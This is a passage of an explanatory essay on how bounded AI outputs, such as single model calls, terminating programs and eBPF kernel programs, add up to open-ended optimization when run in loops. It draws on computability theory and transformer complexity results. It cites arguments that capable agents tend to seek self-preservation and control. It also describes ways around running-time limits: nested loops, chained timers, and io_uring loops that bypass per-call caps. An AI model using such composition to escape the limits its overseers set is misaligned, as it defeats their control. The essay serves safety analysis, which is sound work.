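# How Bounded AI Outputs Become Open-Ended Optimizers When They Are Run Repeatedly

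## Bounded steps, loops and optimization

A bounded output is a result with a preset limit on its length, its running time, how far ahead it plans or how much optimization goes into it. Examples include a single chatbot reply, a delivery route of ten stops and the result of a program that must finish within a second. In practice, software, a person or an institution usually acts on the output, feeds the result back and asks for another. The repeated process can behave quite differently from any one of its steps. AI safety researchers worry that bounded steps could add up to open-ended optimization, which is the continued selection of better-scoring results with no preset limit on steps or score.

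### Why restrict an AI's outputs

The usual case for restriction starts from the dangers of agents, systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that self-preservation and control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so a capable enough agent will tend to seek both, whatever goal its designers gave it. Nobody yet knows how to write goals that reliably prevent this. They therefore list ways to weaken the agent: confine its knowledge to one domain, narrow its range of actions, or shorten its horizon, the number of future steps that a plan or training objective considers. An AI with a short horizon should be bad at making long, dangerous plans.

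Bounded outputs are also attractive simply because a person can read a finite plan before anyone carries it out, and can wait for a program that is sure to end.

Three restricted forms come up again and again:

- A **step function** is a fixed rule that takes the current state and returns the next one. A single forward pass of a language model, the calculation that yields its next fragment of text, is an example.
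- A **fixed plan** is a finite list of actions, chosen beforehand and carried out without revision. A plan with ten actions contains no eleventh.
- A **program certain to stop** halts on every input. Computability theory calls such programs total, and Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend the word to any agent that halts on every context it could receive, as language models do.

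These forms limit the size of one change, the reach of one plan or the duration of one calculation, but they don't limit how the output is used once it is delivered. Bengio and colleagues concede that anyone could turn the restricted system they favour, an AI that only answers questions, into an agent by asking it what to do and continuously feeding it the results. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents the later version of the proposal, offers guarantees about the predictor alone, and these "do not preclude" its use inside an agentic system.

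### The parts of a loop

A loop runs the same bounded part repeatedly and feeds the results of earlier runs into later ones. In symbols,

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

where x(t) is the state after t runs and F is the bounded part. F never changes. After three runs the state is F(F(F(x(0)))), and whatever limit holds for F holds at each of the three applications. The formula puts no limit on t.

Many real parts involve chance. A language model, for example, usually samples its next word from a set of candidates. The formula covers these parts too, because x(t) can include random bits. Franco and Gershenson point out that one can always turn a random agent into a deterministic one by adding random bits to its input.

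Coding agents, language models that write and run software, make a convenient illustration. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on the formula that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model's output is a request, say to open a file or run a test. A harness carries out the request and adds the outcome to the model's next input. The harness is the software around a language model that supplies its input, runs its tools and determines whether to call it again. The parts of the loop are then these:

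- The **bounded part** is one call to the model.
- The **runner** is whatever calls the bounded part again: a program, a person or an institution. Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describes the practice in his title as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. The runner used to be a programmer at a keyboard and is now a script.
- The **carried state** is what remains from one run to the next, such as text, files, a database or changes in the world. In Franco and Gershenson's formal model it is a list that starts with the user's request and grows by one entry each time a tool returns an answer.
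- The **selection signal** is the score, test or judgement that determines which results the runner keeps.
- The **stopping rule** is the condition under which the runner ceases to call the bounded part.

The selection signal can be quite crude. Ronacher (2026) observes in *The Coming Loop* that many successful loops use another language model as the judge, and that the signal does not have to be objective or binary as long as it is useful enough to drive another iteration.

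A loop can stop when it uses up a fixed budget or when its results meet a condition. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes a description of a command for Anthropic's model Claude that uses both rules. Each time Claude is about to finish, an evaluator model checks the user's condition and sends Claude back to work if it isn't met. This repeats until the condition is met or a set number of turns has passed. The turn limit is a form of fuel, which is a budget of steps, calls, time or money fixed before a loop starts. Fuel runs out regardless of the results, but the condition stops the loop only if the evaluator judges that it has been met, which may never happen.

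Loops can also run inside other loops. Ronacher distinguishes the loop inside a coding agent, where the model calls tools until it produces an answer, from an outer loop, where a harness takes that answer and may continue the session, start a new one with altered context or pass the task to another machine. A complete agent session is then one bounded step of the outer loop, and the agent's stopping rule ends the session but not the outer loop.

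### Duration, computing power, optimization and goals

Running indefinitely, being able to do anything, and pursuing something are separate properties. A loop can have one without the others, though it is easy to assume that the first implies the second and the second implies the third.

Running for a long time is the least interesting way for a loop to be open-ended. A digital clock has a bounded step (advance by one second), state carried from one step to the next (the time on the display) and no stopping rule. It runs until the power fails, but it passes through the same 86,400 states every day.

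A universal machine can run any program supplied to it. A single forward pass of a language model is a bounded computation, but a fixed model becomes universal once a loop connects it to an external memory. Universality describes what a system could do given a suitable input, so a universal machine running the clock program still just tells the time.

Optimization is harder to define. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on the theory of agents, reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, though people tend to feel they recognize one on sight. As a working definition, a process optimizes when it moves its state towards better-scoring results from many different starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. This definition is loose, since a program that only adds one to a counter would meet it if someone scored states by the size of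 the number. But it does exclude the clock for any score that favours a particular time of day, because the display moves away from that time as readily as towards it.

Having a goal is different from optimizing, and writers use the word "goal" in different ways. When Willison writes that an agent works "to achieve a goal", he means that the loop has a stopping condition. Bengio and colleagues mean more than this in the 2025 paper, where they treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on the actions available to a system, how goal-directed it is, and its intelligence. A beginner at chess has the goal of winning but may get no closer to it for months, and so has a goal while optimizing very little. Optimization by a component that has no goal can be written in a few lines of code.

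### A worked example: one hundred bits

In this example, a string of 100 bits starts out different from a target string in every position. The score is the number of bits that match the target, so it starts at 0. Each time the bounded part runs, it flips one bit chosen at random. It has no access to the target or the score, and it keeps no memory. The cases that follow differ only in the runner.

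Suppose the runner starts every run from the original string, which has no bits right. Each run then returns a string with one bit right. Picking the best result from a million runs does not help, because none has more than one bit right.

**Carrying the result over.** Now let the runner pass each result on as the next input, without looking at the score. If m bits are right, the next flip spoils a right bit with probability m/100 and corrects a wrong one with probability (100 − m)/100. The average change in the score is therefore

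(100 − m)/100 − m/100 = 1 − m/50

which is +1 at the start, zero at 50 and −0.8 at 90. The string drifts to the middle and is pulled back whenever it strays. Probability theorists know this process as the Ehrenfest urn: at each step someone picks one of M balls at random and moves it to the other of two urns. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate text, sets out the correspondence, in which every bit is a ball and its value is the urn that holds it. In the long run the number of balls in one urn follows the binomial distribution, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explain, exactly as if someone had tossed a fair coin for each ball. With 100 bits this means an average of 50 right and a standard deviation of 5, so the score lies between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

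The string does reach 100 eventually. Song and Yao (2016), in *A new method for computing the expected waiting time*, proved a formula for how long it takes to move every ball from one urn to the other. For two urns and 100 balls the expected number of steps is

50 × (2/1 + 2^2/2 + 2^3/3 + … + 2^100/100)

The last term contributes half of 2^100 and the one before it about a quarter. The total is 1.01 × 2^100, or 1.28 × 10^30 flips, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion flips a second. The total is this large because there are 2^100 possible strings, and a walk that favours none of them takes about 2^100 flips to reach a particular one.

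**Adding selection.** Finally, let the runner compare scores and keep the new string unless its score is lower. Every flip moves the score up or down by one, so here the rule amounts to keeping improvements only. Doerr (2018), in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*, analyses this procedure under the name randomized local search and shows that it is equivalent to collecting a full set of coupons, one random coupon at a time. When k bits are still wrong, a flip corrects one of them with probability k/100, which takes 100/k runs on average. Adding up the waits from k = 100 down to k = 1 gives

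100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/2 + 100/1 = 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100)

The sum in brackets is the 100th harmonic number, 5.187, so the loop needs about 519 runs on average. Progress slows as the loop goes on, with the first 50 bits taking about 69 runs and the last ten about 293, including 100 for the last bit.

Without selection, the gap between the average score and 50 shrinks by 2% with each flip, so the average after t flips is 50 × (1 − 0.98^t). With selection, a bit becomes right when the program first picks it and stays right, so the average is 100 × (1 − 0.99^t).

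| Runs | Restarted each time | Carried over, no selection | Carried over, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 31.8 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 43.4 | 63.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 49.1 | 86.6 |
| 500 | 1 | 50.0 | 99.3 |

After ten runs, the two loops that carry state are almost impossible to tell apart, so someone who tested them only briefly would conclude that selection made no difference.

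The two loops also respond differently to a disturbance. If both strings are set to 90 correct bits, the loop with selection fixes the ten wrong ones in about 293 runs on average, while the loop without selection falls to an average of about 55 correct bits after a hundred more flips.

### What the loop needs in order to optimize

Repetition alone, then, does not optimize. The restarted program never gets past one bit, however long it runs, and the program with carried state but no selection spends almost all its time near 50. The number of runs falls from 10^30 to 519 because of a comparison in the runner, outside the part that anyone would have inspected.

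Selection helps a little even when no state carries over between runs. Doerr also covers pure random search, where every run produces a new random string. Finding the target this way takes 2^100 runs on average, but the best of 519 strings has, on average, about 65 of its 100 bits right, compared with 50 for a typical random string. It still falls far short of 100 because no draw builds on the one before.

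The two ingredients are enough only if the signal also reflects partial progress. If the test can return only "all correct" or "not all correct", every string other than the target gets the same score, the runner accepts every flip, and the process is again the unselected walk, which takes 10^30 steps.

A signal can also register progress on the wrong thing. In most practical loops the score is a proxy, such as a test suite result or a judge's rating, that can be measured in place of what someone wants. If the score counts only 60 of the 100 bits, the loop gets all 60 right after about 468 runs and shows a perfect score. The runner lets the other 40 bits change freely, so only about 20 of them are right at any time. The string is then about 80% correct, and more runs will not improve it.

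The bounded part never changed more than one bit per run. When the runner restarts from the original each time, no result differs from the original by more than one bit. When the runner carries results over, the one-bit limit restricts only how fast the result can change. Reaching the target takes at least 100 runs, and nothing in the bounded part prevents the loop from running that many times. Fuel for only 50 runs restores a firm bound, because those runs can correct at most 50 bits, but the fuel limit is part of the loop and someone has to set it there.

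The answer is seldom this easy to find for real systems. Franco and Gershenson define safety formally as never running a dangerous program, and show that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely together. Safety in this sense therefore does not carry over from parts to wholes, though other properties may. For each kind of restricted AI, the question is which limits on the parts also limit the whole.

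## Programs that always stop, run again by the system around them

The strongest limit anyone can put on a program is a proof that it will stop. Since the 1920s, mathematicians have studied the functions that such programs compute. By 1943 they knew that repeating such a program, with no limit on the number of repetitions, is enough to compute anything a computer can compute.

### Loops with a limit fixed before entry

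The best-known programs that always stop compute the primitive recursive functions. They may contain loops, but each program has to settle how many times a loop will run before entering it. The programmer matklad, in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, builds them from very little: the number 0, the operations of adding one and subtracting one, the freedom to feed the result of one function into another, and a loop written

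LOOP(start, f, n)

which applies f to the starting value n times. The body of the loop cannot alter n. Adding y to x means adding one to x, y times over. Repeated addition gives multiplication, and repeated multiplication gives powers.

When it isn't obvious how many turns a loop needs, the programmer can use an overestimate. For example, a program can find the remainder of x divided by m by subtracting m until the result is smaller than m. This never takes more than x subtractions, so a loop of x turns is enough, and any extra turns leave the result unchanged.

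With these tools a program can imitate any computer for a limited time. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, looks up the matching rule, writes a symbol, moves one place along the tape and enters a new internal state. matklad represents the internal state and the two halves of the tape as three numbers a, b and c, and packs them into a single number, 2^a × 3^b × 5^c. One step of the machine is then a piece of arithmetic on that number, and

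LOOP(initial configuration, single step, n)

is the machine's configuration after n steps. It follows that fixed loops can do the work of any Turing machine whose running time has a primitive recursive limit. That limit can be as generous as 2^(2^N) steps for an input of size N, which covers nearly every algorithm anyone uses.

Such generous limits also mean that a program guaranteed to stop can run for an extremely long time first. To measure how fast these functions can grow, matklad defines a series in which A₁ adds one to its input x, and each later function applies the previous one x + 2 times, starting from x.

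| Function | Rule | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | add one | 2 |
| A₂ | apply A₁ x + 2 times | 4 |
| A₃ | apply A₂ x + 2 times | 22 |
| A₄ | apply A₃ x + 2 times | a number with 121 million digits |

Every loop here runs a fixed number of times, and for A₄(1) the outermost loop runs only three times. A program that counted up to A₄(1) would be certain to stop, but no physical computer could finish running it.

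A total language is a programming language whose programs all stop. If a computer can list the language's programs that turn one whole number into another, then the language cannot express every calculation that always finishes. For example, let d(n) be the result of running the nth program on the number n and adding one. Calculating d(n) always finishes, but the result differs from the nth program's result on n, so no program on the list computes d. The language therefore cannot express its own interpreter, a program that can run any listed program, because adding one to the interpreter's result would give d.

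### One search without a limit

The missing operation is unbounded search, written μ. The expression μy. R(x, y) means the smallest whole number y that makes R(x, y) true. A program finds it by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returning the first number that passes. If the test is "y × y = x", the search returns 3 when x is 9 and runs forever when x is 10, even though each test is only a multiplication and a comparison. The programmer could make this whole search primitive recursive by stopping it at y = x, since no larger number can be the square root, but other tests have no such limit.

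The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1943 that a single search of this sort is enough for every computable function. His normal form theorem is

φ_e(x) = U(μy. T(e, x, y))

Programs are finite texts, so we can number them, and φ_e is the function that program number e computes. T checks whether the number y encodes a complete record of program e running on input x. The record must begin in the right starting state, each entry must follow from the previous one by a single step of the program, and the last entry must be a halting state. U then extracts the result from the record. T and U are primitive recursive, so they stop on every input.

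For an example, let program e halve its number when it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. It stops on reaching 1 and returns the number of steps it took. Starting from 4, it passes through 4, 2 and 1. Using these as the exponents of successive primes, as matklad does for configurations, turns the record into the number

2^4 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 720

The search tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and T rejects every number below 720. At 720, T recovers the list 4, 2, 1 from the prime factors, confirms each step and accepts. U counts the steps and returns 2.

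The same reasoning covers every program. If program e stops on input x, its record is finite, so some number encodes it and the search eventually finds that number. If the program never stops, it has no complete record, so T rejects every number and the search also runs forever. Only the number e changes from one computable function to another.

This method is impractical because the encoding numbers get too large. When the example program starts from 3 instead of 4, it takes seven steps, and the number that encodes them is about 1.6 × 10^39. A practical runner keeps only the latest state, repeatedly applying the step function to it and checking whether to stop. This is the loop x(t+1) = F(x(t)) with a stopping rule, and it computes the same functions.

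No computable limit, however large, can replace the unbounded search for every program and input. Suppose a computable formula B(e, x) gave a number at least as large as the y that the search would find, whenever such a y exists. We could then determine whether program e stops on input x by checking every number up to B(e, x). Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for all programs and inputs, so no such formula exists. A runner can still impose a limit, but for some programs it will cut off calculations that would have finished.

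The search is powerful, but it doesn't optimize anything. It tries numbers in order, and T's result for one number doesn't affect which number comes next.

### A total language that can describe any computation

Some programmers prefer total languages because a program that is certain to return an answer is easier to trust. They usually concede that such a language is not Turing-complete, meaning it cannot compute everything a Turing machine can. McBride (2015), in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, calls this a false confession. He advocates total languages himself, and his paper is also a working program in one of them, Agda.

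McBride separates describing a computation from carrying it out. A recursive function, meaning one that calls itself, might never finish, so a total language normally rejects it unless the language's checker can verify that the calls end. McBride's functions return a tree of requests and responses instead of calling themselves. Each tree is either a finished value or a request to compute the function at some input s, together with instructions for continuing once the response arrives. Each request has a branch for every possible response, and the values are at the leaves.

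McBride illustrates this with a needlessly complicated definition of a function f that returns its input. It gives 0 for 0, and for n + 1 it gives one more than f(f(n)). Agda rejects the direct definition because its check cannot verify that the inner call's result is always smaller than n + 1. The tree version requests f(n), then requests f of the response, and adds one to the second response. Agda accepts this version because the tree only contains the two requests and doesn't specify how they will be answered. Agda would even accept the tree version of the useless definition f(s) = f(s), which just requests f(s).

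The same method covers every Turing machine. McBride's function "halting" takes a test for whether a state is final, a step function and a starting state:

- If the starting state is final, return it.
- Otherwise, apply the step function once and request "halting" at the new state.

For a Turing machine, the state is the machine's internal state and its tape, and the step function looks up the matching rule and applies it. Each tree contains at most one request, so the language can guarantee that building the tree will finish. Whether the machine itself halts is left to whoever answers the requests.

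To carry out the computation, McBride adds fuel, which he calls petrol. His engine receives a number n and replaces requests with the trees they ask for, n times over. If a finished value has appeared by then, the answer is "yes" with that value. If a request is still outstanding, the answer is "no". With the halving-and-tripling rule and a starting value of 4, this happens:

- With no fuel, the tree is a request for the computation from 2, so the answer is "no".
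- One unit replaces it with a request for the computation from 1, and the answer is still "no".
- Two units reach the finished value, and the answer is "yes, 1".

Starting at 6 takes eight units of fuel, and starting at 27 takes 111. Extra fuel never turns a "yes" into a "no", and for any fixed n the engine is primitive recursive. But a "no" could mean either that the machine needs one more step or that it will run forever.

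The amount of work one unit of fuel allows depends on the program. McBride describes the engine as using one unit for each recursive call, but his definition uses one unit to replace all outstanding requests at once. The difference doesn't matter for "halting", which has one request at a time, but it does for the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A definition that requests both of them needs only 29 units to reach the 30th number but makes about 2.7 million calls. The fuel limits the depth of the computation, and the total work can grow exponentially with that depth.

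In Agda, a user can evaluate the program with the amount of fuel left blank. When evaluation stalls, the user replaces the blank with one unit of fuel plus a new blank and continues, repeating this as many times as they like. McBride calls this a clumsy way to consent to further execution compared with keeping the electricity on, but says it reproduces the ordinary experience of running a program that may never end.

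McBride largely rejects the claim that total languages are not Turing-complete. He allows that a pedant could still insist on it, because the surrounding system executes the program, for as long as its user will tolerate. But the same language can be run in several ways, so he considers it careless to call a language complete or incomplete without specifying which one.

The pedant has a reasonable objection, since the argument with the function d still holds. No program inside the language can take an arbitrary Turing machine and always return the right result or correctly report that there is none, and McBride notes that a total language cannot prove that its own evaluator stops. But choosing a total language does not prevent a system from performing arbitrary computation, because the language can describe every computation and a runner that keeps adding fuel can carry it out.

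Fuel can be supplied as a program runs instead of being set as a number at the start. In a construction by Venanzio Capretta, which McBride also connects to his trees, a computation pauses periodically so that the system or person running it can either interrupt it or let it continue. Each stretch between pauses is certain to end, but the number of stretches depends on the program and on how many times it is allowed to continue.

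### Checked programs in the Linux kernel

Before running certain programs, the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, checks that they will stop. These programs use a system called eBPF, which lets administrators add small programs to a running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or trace a fault. The kernel runs them in the middle of time-critical work, so one that never finished could freeze the machine. Before loading a program, a component called the verifier examines the paths it could take and rejects it if it might access memory improperly or fail to stop. Early versions capped the number of instructions and banned all loops. Developers gradually loosened these rules, partly because the verifier improved and partly because long, complicated programs turned out to be useful (Alden, 2025, *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*).

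Programs that pass the check can call helper functions, which are ordinary kernel code that the verifier does not examine. One of them, bpf_loop, runs a given function a given number of times, much like matklad's LOOP, and one bpf_loop can contain another. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) nested these calls in a program that made random reads and writes to a stored table. The verifier accepted the program, and they could set its running time by changing the number of iterations. They ran it for 800 seconds. It held a lock the whole time that prevents the kernel from freeing old data, and the kernel began to report stalls. They calculated that with more nesting, and with calls that hand over from one eBPF program to the next, they could write a program that would run for millions of years.

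The measured part of this result is 800 seconds, and the rest is extrapolation, but the arithmetic is easy to believe. A kernel developer, Dwivedi (2025), in *Timed may_goto*, reports that an empty eBPF loop takes about 10 milliseconds to complete 8,388,608 turns, the maximum for a single loop of that type. At 1.19 nanoseconds per turn, nesting full-length loops would give these times:

| Loops nested | Turns of the innermost loop | Running time |
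|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 million | 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | 7.0 × 10^13 | 23 hours |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 22,000 years |
| 4 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 190 billion years |

Much smaller loops can also cause trouble. Sahu and Williams's November 2023 slides, *When BPF programs need to die*, include an example in which a loop of 100,000 iterations, nested inside a loop of 1,000, prints a short message each time and runs for about two minutes.

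A verifier could check how long a program will run as well as whether it will stop. In *Enabling BPF Runtime policies for better BPF management*, Sahu and Williams (2023) modified the verifier to add up the best and worst times of every path, using measured times for the helpers. They tested 13 sample programs, and every running time fell within the predicted range. For a program with two nested loops, the predicted maximum was 180 milliseconds and the measured time was 125. Some ranges were very wide because the helpers' speed depends on their inputs and on what else the machine is doing. One program that took 88 nanoseconds had a predicted range of 48 to 4,028. An administrator who accepted only programs with a safe predicted worst case would reject many that are fast in practice.

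### What has changed since 2023

Jia and colleagues proposed having the system enforce termination while programs run. Programmers would write extensions in a safe subset of the language Rust, whose compiler would check memory use, and a watchdog timer would stop any program that ran too long. A follow-up, *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025), describes a system of this kind, built without the separate verifier.

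The main kernel kept its verifier, but in March 2025 it gained a time limit for loops that use an instruction called may_goto. These loops used to be stopped after about 8 million iterations. Dwivedi replaced that count with a limit of 250 milliseconds to allow longer loops, since some programs have to wait for a lock. An empty loop can now run for 590 million iterations, but a loop that does slow work on each iteration may be stopped sooner than before. According to the note with the Linux kernel's equivalent change for IBM mainframes, that change was made because the count alone could not prevent a program from running for a very long time.

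The time limit also has gaps. To save time, the kernel reads the clock only once every 65,535 iterations of a loop. The code in the Linux kernel's *Add verifier support for timed may_goto* shows that the first reading only starts the timer, so a loop that takes one millisecond per iteration would run for more than two minutes before the kernel could stop it. The limit also doesn't apply to the bpf_loop helper that Jia and colleagues nested. Dwivedi left a limit on the whole program's running time to later work on cancelling programs.

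Cancelling a running program is difficult because of the state it carries. If the kernel kills it halfway through, it may still hold a lock, and everything that needs the lock would then wait forever. In April 2025, Raj Sahu proposed in *Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination* that the kernel replace the slow helper calls in a running program with stubs that return at once, so that the program quickly reaches its normal end and releases whatever it holds. Someone replied on the developers' mailing list that a user could chain 32 programs together, let each use up its own timer, and so multiply the time limit by 32. Sahu and a colleague submitted a new version that September, with tests for long-running nested loops.

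In March 2026 the kernel gained an explicit outer loop in io_uring, an interface that lets an application queue requests to the kernel, such as reading a file or sending data, and collect the results later. Switching back to the application after each batch of results takes time, so *BPF controlled io_uring* (Begunkov, 2026) lets an eBPF program inside the kernel read the results and queue the next requests. Each time the program finishes, it returns one of two values. "Continue" makes the kernel call it again, after waiting for more results if the program has requested that, and "stop" returns control to the application. The kernel's loop has no limit on the number of iterations.

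Each call still has to satisfy the verifier. But Alden (2026) points out in *BPF comes to io_uring at last* that the program can request any number of calls, which "effectively bypasses" the limit on operations in a single execution. An application could in theory start such a loop and never get control back. In Kleene's terms, the eBPF program is the part that always stops, and the kernel's loop is the unbounded search. The queues in shared memory hold the state carried from one call to the next.

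### What a guaranteed stop is worth

A proof of termination covers only one call. If a runner makes at most n calls and each takes at most c seconds, the calls together take at most n × c seconds, whatever the program does. Fuel therefore bounds the whole loop if the runner sets it and the program cannot add to it.

The weak point is c, because a program that stops on every input need not have one time limit that holds for every input. Consider a step that always stops and doubles the length of a text. After 40 calls, a single character has become about a trillion, and the last call takes roughly half a trillion times as long as the first. A limit of 40 calls guarantees that the run ends but does little to limit the time or memory it uses before then. The runner has to meter the resource that matters and count it across every nested or chained part. Otherwise, the 32 timers in the mailing-list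 example will add up to far too much time even though each one is correct. For programs from untrusted sources, matklad recommends this kind of metering, with every elementary step counted and the program stopped when the count runs out. The method works in any language, total or not, so a runner with a reliable meter gains little protection from a proof that the program would have stopped eventually.

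Short calls have a practical advantage, because the system running them can stop the loop between calls. The 800-second program was one call, and the kernel had no safe point at which to end it. The io_uring loop has no fixed limit, but control returns to the kernel after every call. According to the eBPF Docs' page *Struct ops io_uring_bpf_ops*, the kernel may end the loop early, for example when someone kills the process, and Alden adds that it then cleans up the queues as normal.

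## Language models that feed on their own output

A language model's forward pass always stops after the same number of stages, however hard the question is. It produces one token, a word or piece of a word. Software adds the token to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 runs. Even the simplest chatbot therefore runs its model in a loop, and theorists have worked out in some detail what the repetition adds.

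### One pass through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The designers fix the number of layers before training, so a longer prompt adds more positions to process side by side but no more layers.

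This makes a transformer resemble a circuit, a network of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* why a single pass stays inside this class. Circuits with majority gates can compute attention's averages at constant depth, and a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth constant.

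Such circuits can do some large tasks easily. For example, a single gate can check whether more than half of a million bits are 1. Tasks in which each step depends on the one before seem to be much harder. One example is working out the final order of five different cups after a long list of rearrangements. A child could do this by moving real cups, and a machine could do it with 120 internal states, one for each possible order. A circuit of constant depth probably can't do it for lists of every length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives other examples, such as determining whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way links.

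The word "probably" is necessary because, as of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length. For a list of any fixed length, a transformer with enough layers can track the cups.

A model's power also depends on its numerical precision. Theorists usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of bits is fixed, the model cannot spread its attention evenly over a long text, and its power falls to AC0, the same class without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot count votes over inputs of every length.

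### Writing a token and reading it back

Merrill and Sabharwal define decoding, the process of generating text one token at a time, as follows. If f(x) is the token that the model produces for the text x, then

f^0(x) = x

f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

where the dot joins a token to the end of a text. The bounded part is f, and the carried state is the text, which grows by one token per run.

Text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. In the cups problem, the model can write down the current order after each rearrangement. The next passes then have to apply only one rearrangement to an order that is already on the page. What a chain of thought adds depends on how its length compares with n, the length of the input:

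| Tokens written before the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine can decide in about n steps, and nothing that needs much more than n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P |
| No limit | Everything a computer can decide |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed only that chains as short as those in the second row stay within the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report the tighter limit in the table, which holds because there are few possible short chains. With an alphabet of two tokens and an input of 1,024 tokens, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can examine all of them at the same time, checking whether the model would have produced each token, and only one version passes. When the chain is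 as long as the input, there are too many versions to check this way.

The other rows follow from a pair of simulations. Write CoT(r) for the problems that a transformer can decide with about r tokens of intermediate text, and TIME(r) for those that a Turing machine can decide in about r steps, where r may depend on n. Up to logarithmic factors on the right,

TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r² + n²)

For the first half, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, producing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. No token stores the whole tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol the machine reads next. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that moment.

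Matching the positions is tricky because attention produces averages instead of sums. If the machine is at cell 3, the average of its moves is 3/10 after ten steps but 3/20 after twenty. Storing 1 divided by the number of steps alongside the average gives the vectors (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20), which point in the same direction. Transformers already contain a normalization step that rescales vectors to a standard length, which makes these two identical.

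The second half proves the converse by having a Turing machine simulate the transformer. The time bound includes a square because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so r tokens need about r²/2 comparisons. Since the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, the two halves together show that transformers with polynomially long chains can solve exactly the problems in P.

Both halves assume logarithmic precision. The first also assumes a slightly idealized transformer:

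- Its attention is saturated, which means that it divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Real models use a function called softmax, which gives every position some weight.
- Each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.
- The normalization step can be applied to a selected part of a position's numbers.

The second half holds with or without these three assumptions. The gap between saturated attention and softmax may not matter much, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can also imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps. As in Kleene's theorem, a part that always stops runs inside a search that may never stop.

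### Why a longer chain reaches more problems

The two simulations leave open whether a modest increase in the number of steps makes any difference. For all they show, n steps and n² steps might solve the same problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that they don't. Their theorem is

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε)) for every ε > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the right side contains everything on the left and something more. Raising the budget from n steps to n^1.01 is enough to make new problems solvable. The budget r must be at least n and must grow without sudden jumps, as n, n² and n log n do.

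The usual way to prove such a theorem for Turing machines is to construct a problem that no machine with the smaller budget can solve, much like the function d that no program in a total language can compute. This requires a machine that can run another machine from its description. Le and colleagues found no clean equivalent for transformers, so they relied on the known result for Turing machines instead. The simulations place CoT(r) inside TIME(r³), and TIME(r⁹) inside CoT(r⁹). Turing machines are known to solve more problems in r⁹ steps than in r³, so transformers must solve more with r⁹ steps than with r.

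We still need to shrink the exponent from 9 to just above 1. Suppose, for contradiction, that n steps and n² steps solve the same problems. Take a problem that a transformer can solve in n³ steps, and attach n^1.5 asterisks to each input. An input of 100 tokens, which takes a million steps to solve, gets 1,000 asterisks, so the number of steps is now about the square of the padded input's length. By the supposition, another transformer can solve the padded problem in roughly 1,000 steps, about one per token. A third transformer can then take the original input, write the asterisks itself and solve the padded problem the same way. This takes around 2,000 steps in total, well under 100² = 10,000. So any problem solvable in n³ steps would also be solvable in n² steps.

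The same argument extends the supposed equality from n³ to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the result about r⁹. For smaller ε, the argument just takes more rounds. Most of the paper is about building transformers that can ignore the asterisks or produce them at the right moment.

Capping the number of steps therefore limits what the loop can compute, and however high the cap is, raising it far enough lets the loop compute more. Not every task benefits from a longer chain, though. The cups problem needs only one proportional to the length of the list. Le and colleagues leave two cases open: budgets smaller than n, for which they expect a similar result, and increases by only a logarithmic factor.

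### One symbol or two

These theorems assume that the model can attend to all of the text, however long it gets. Real models have a context window, a maximum number of tokens they can process at once. If the software drops the oldest tokens when the window is full, the next token depends only on the tokens still in the window. There are finitely many ways to fill a window, so a model without randomness must eventually stop or enter a loop.

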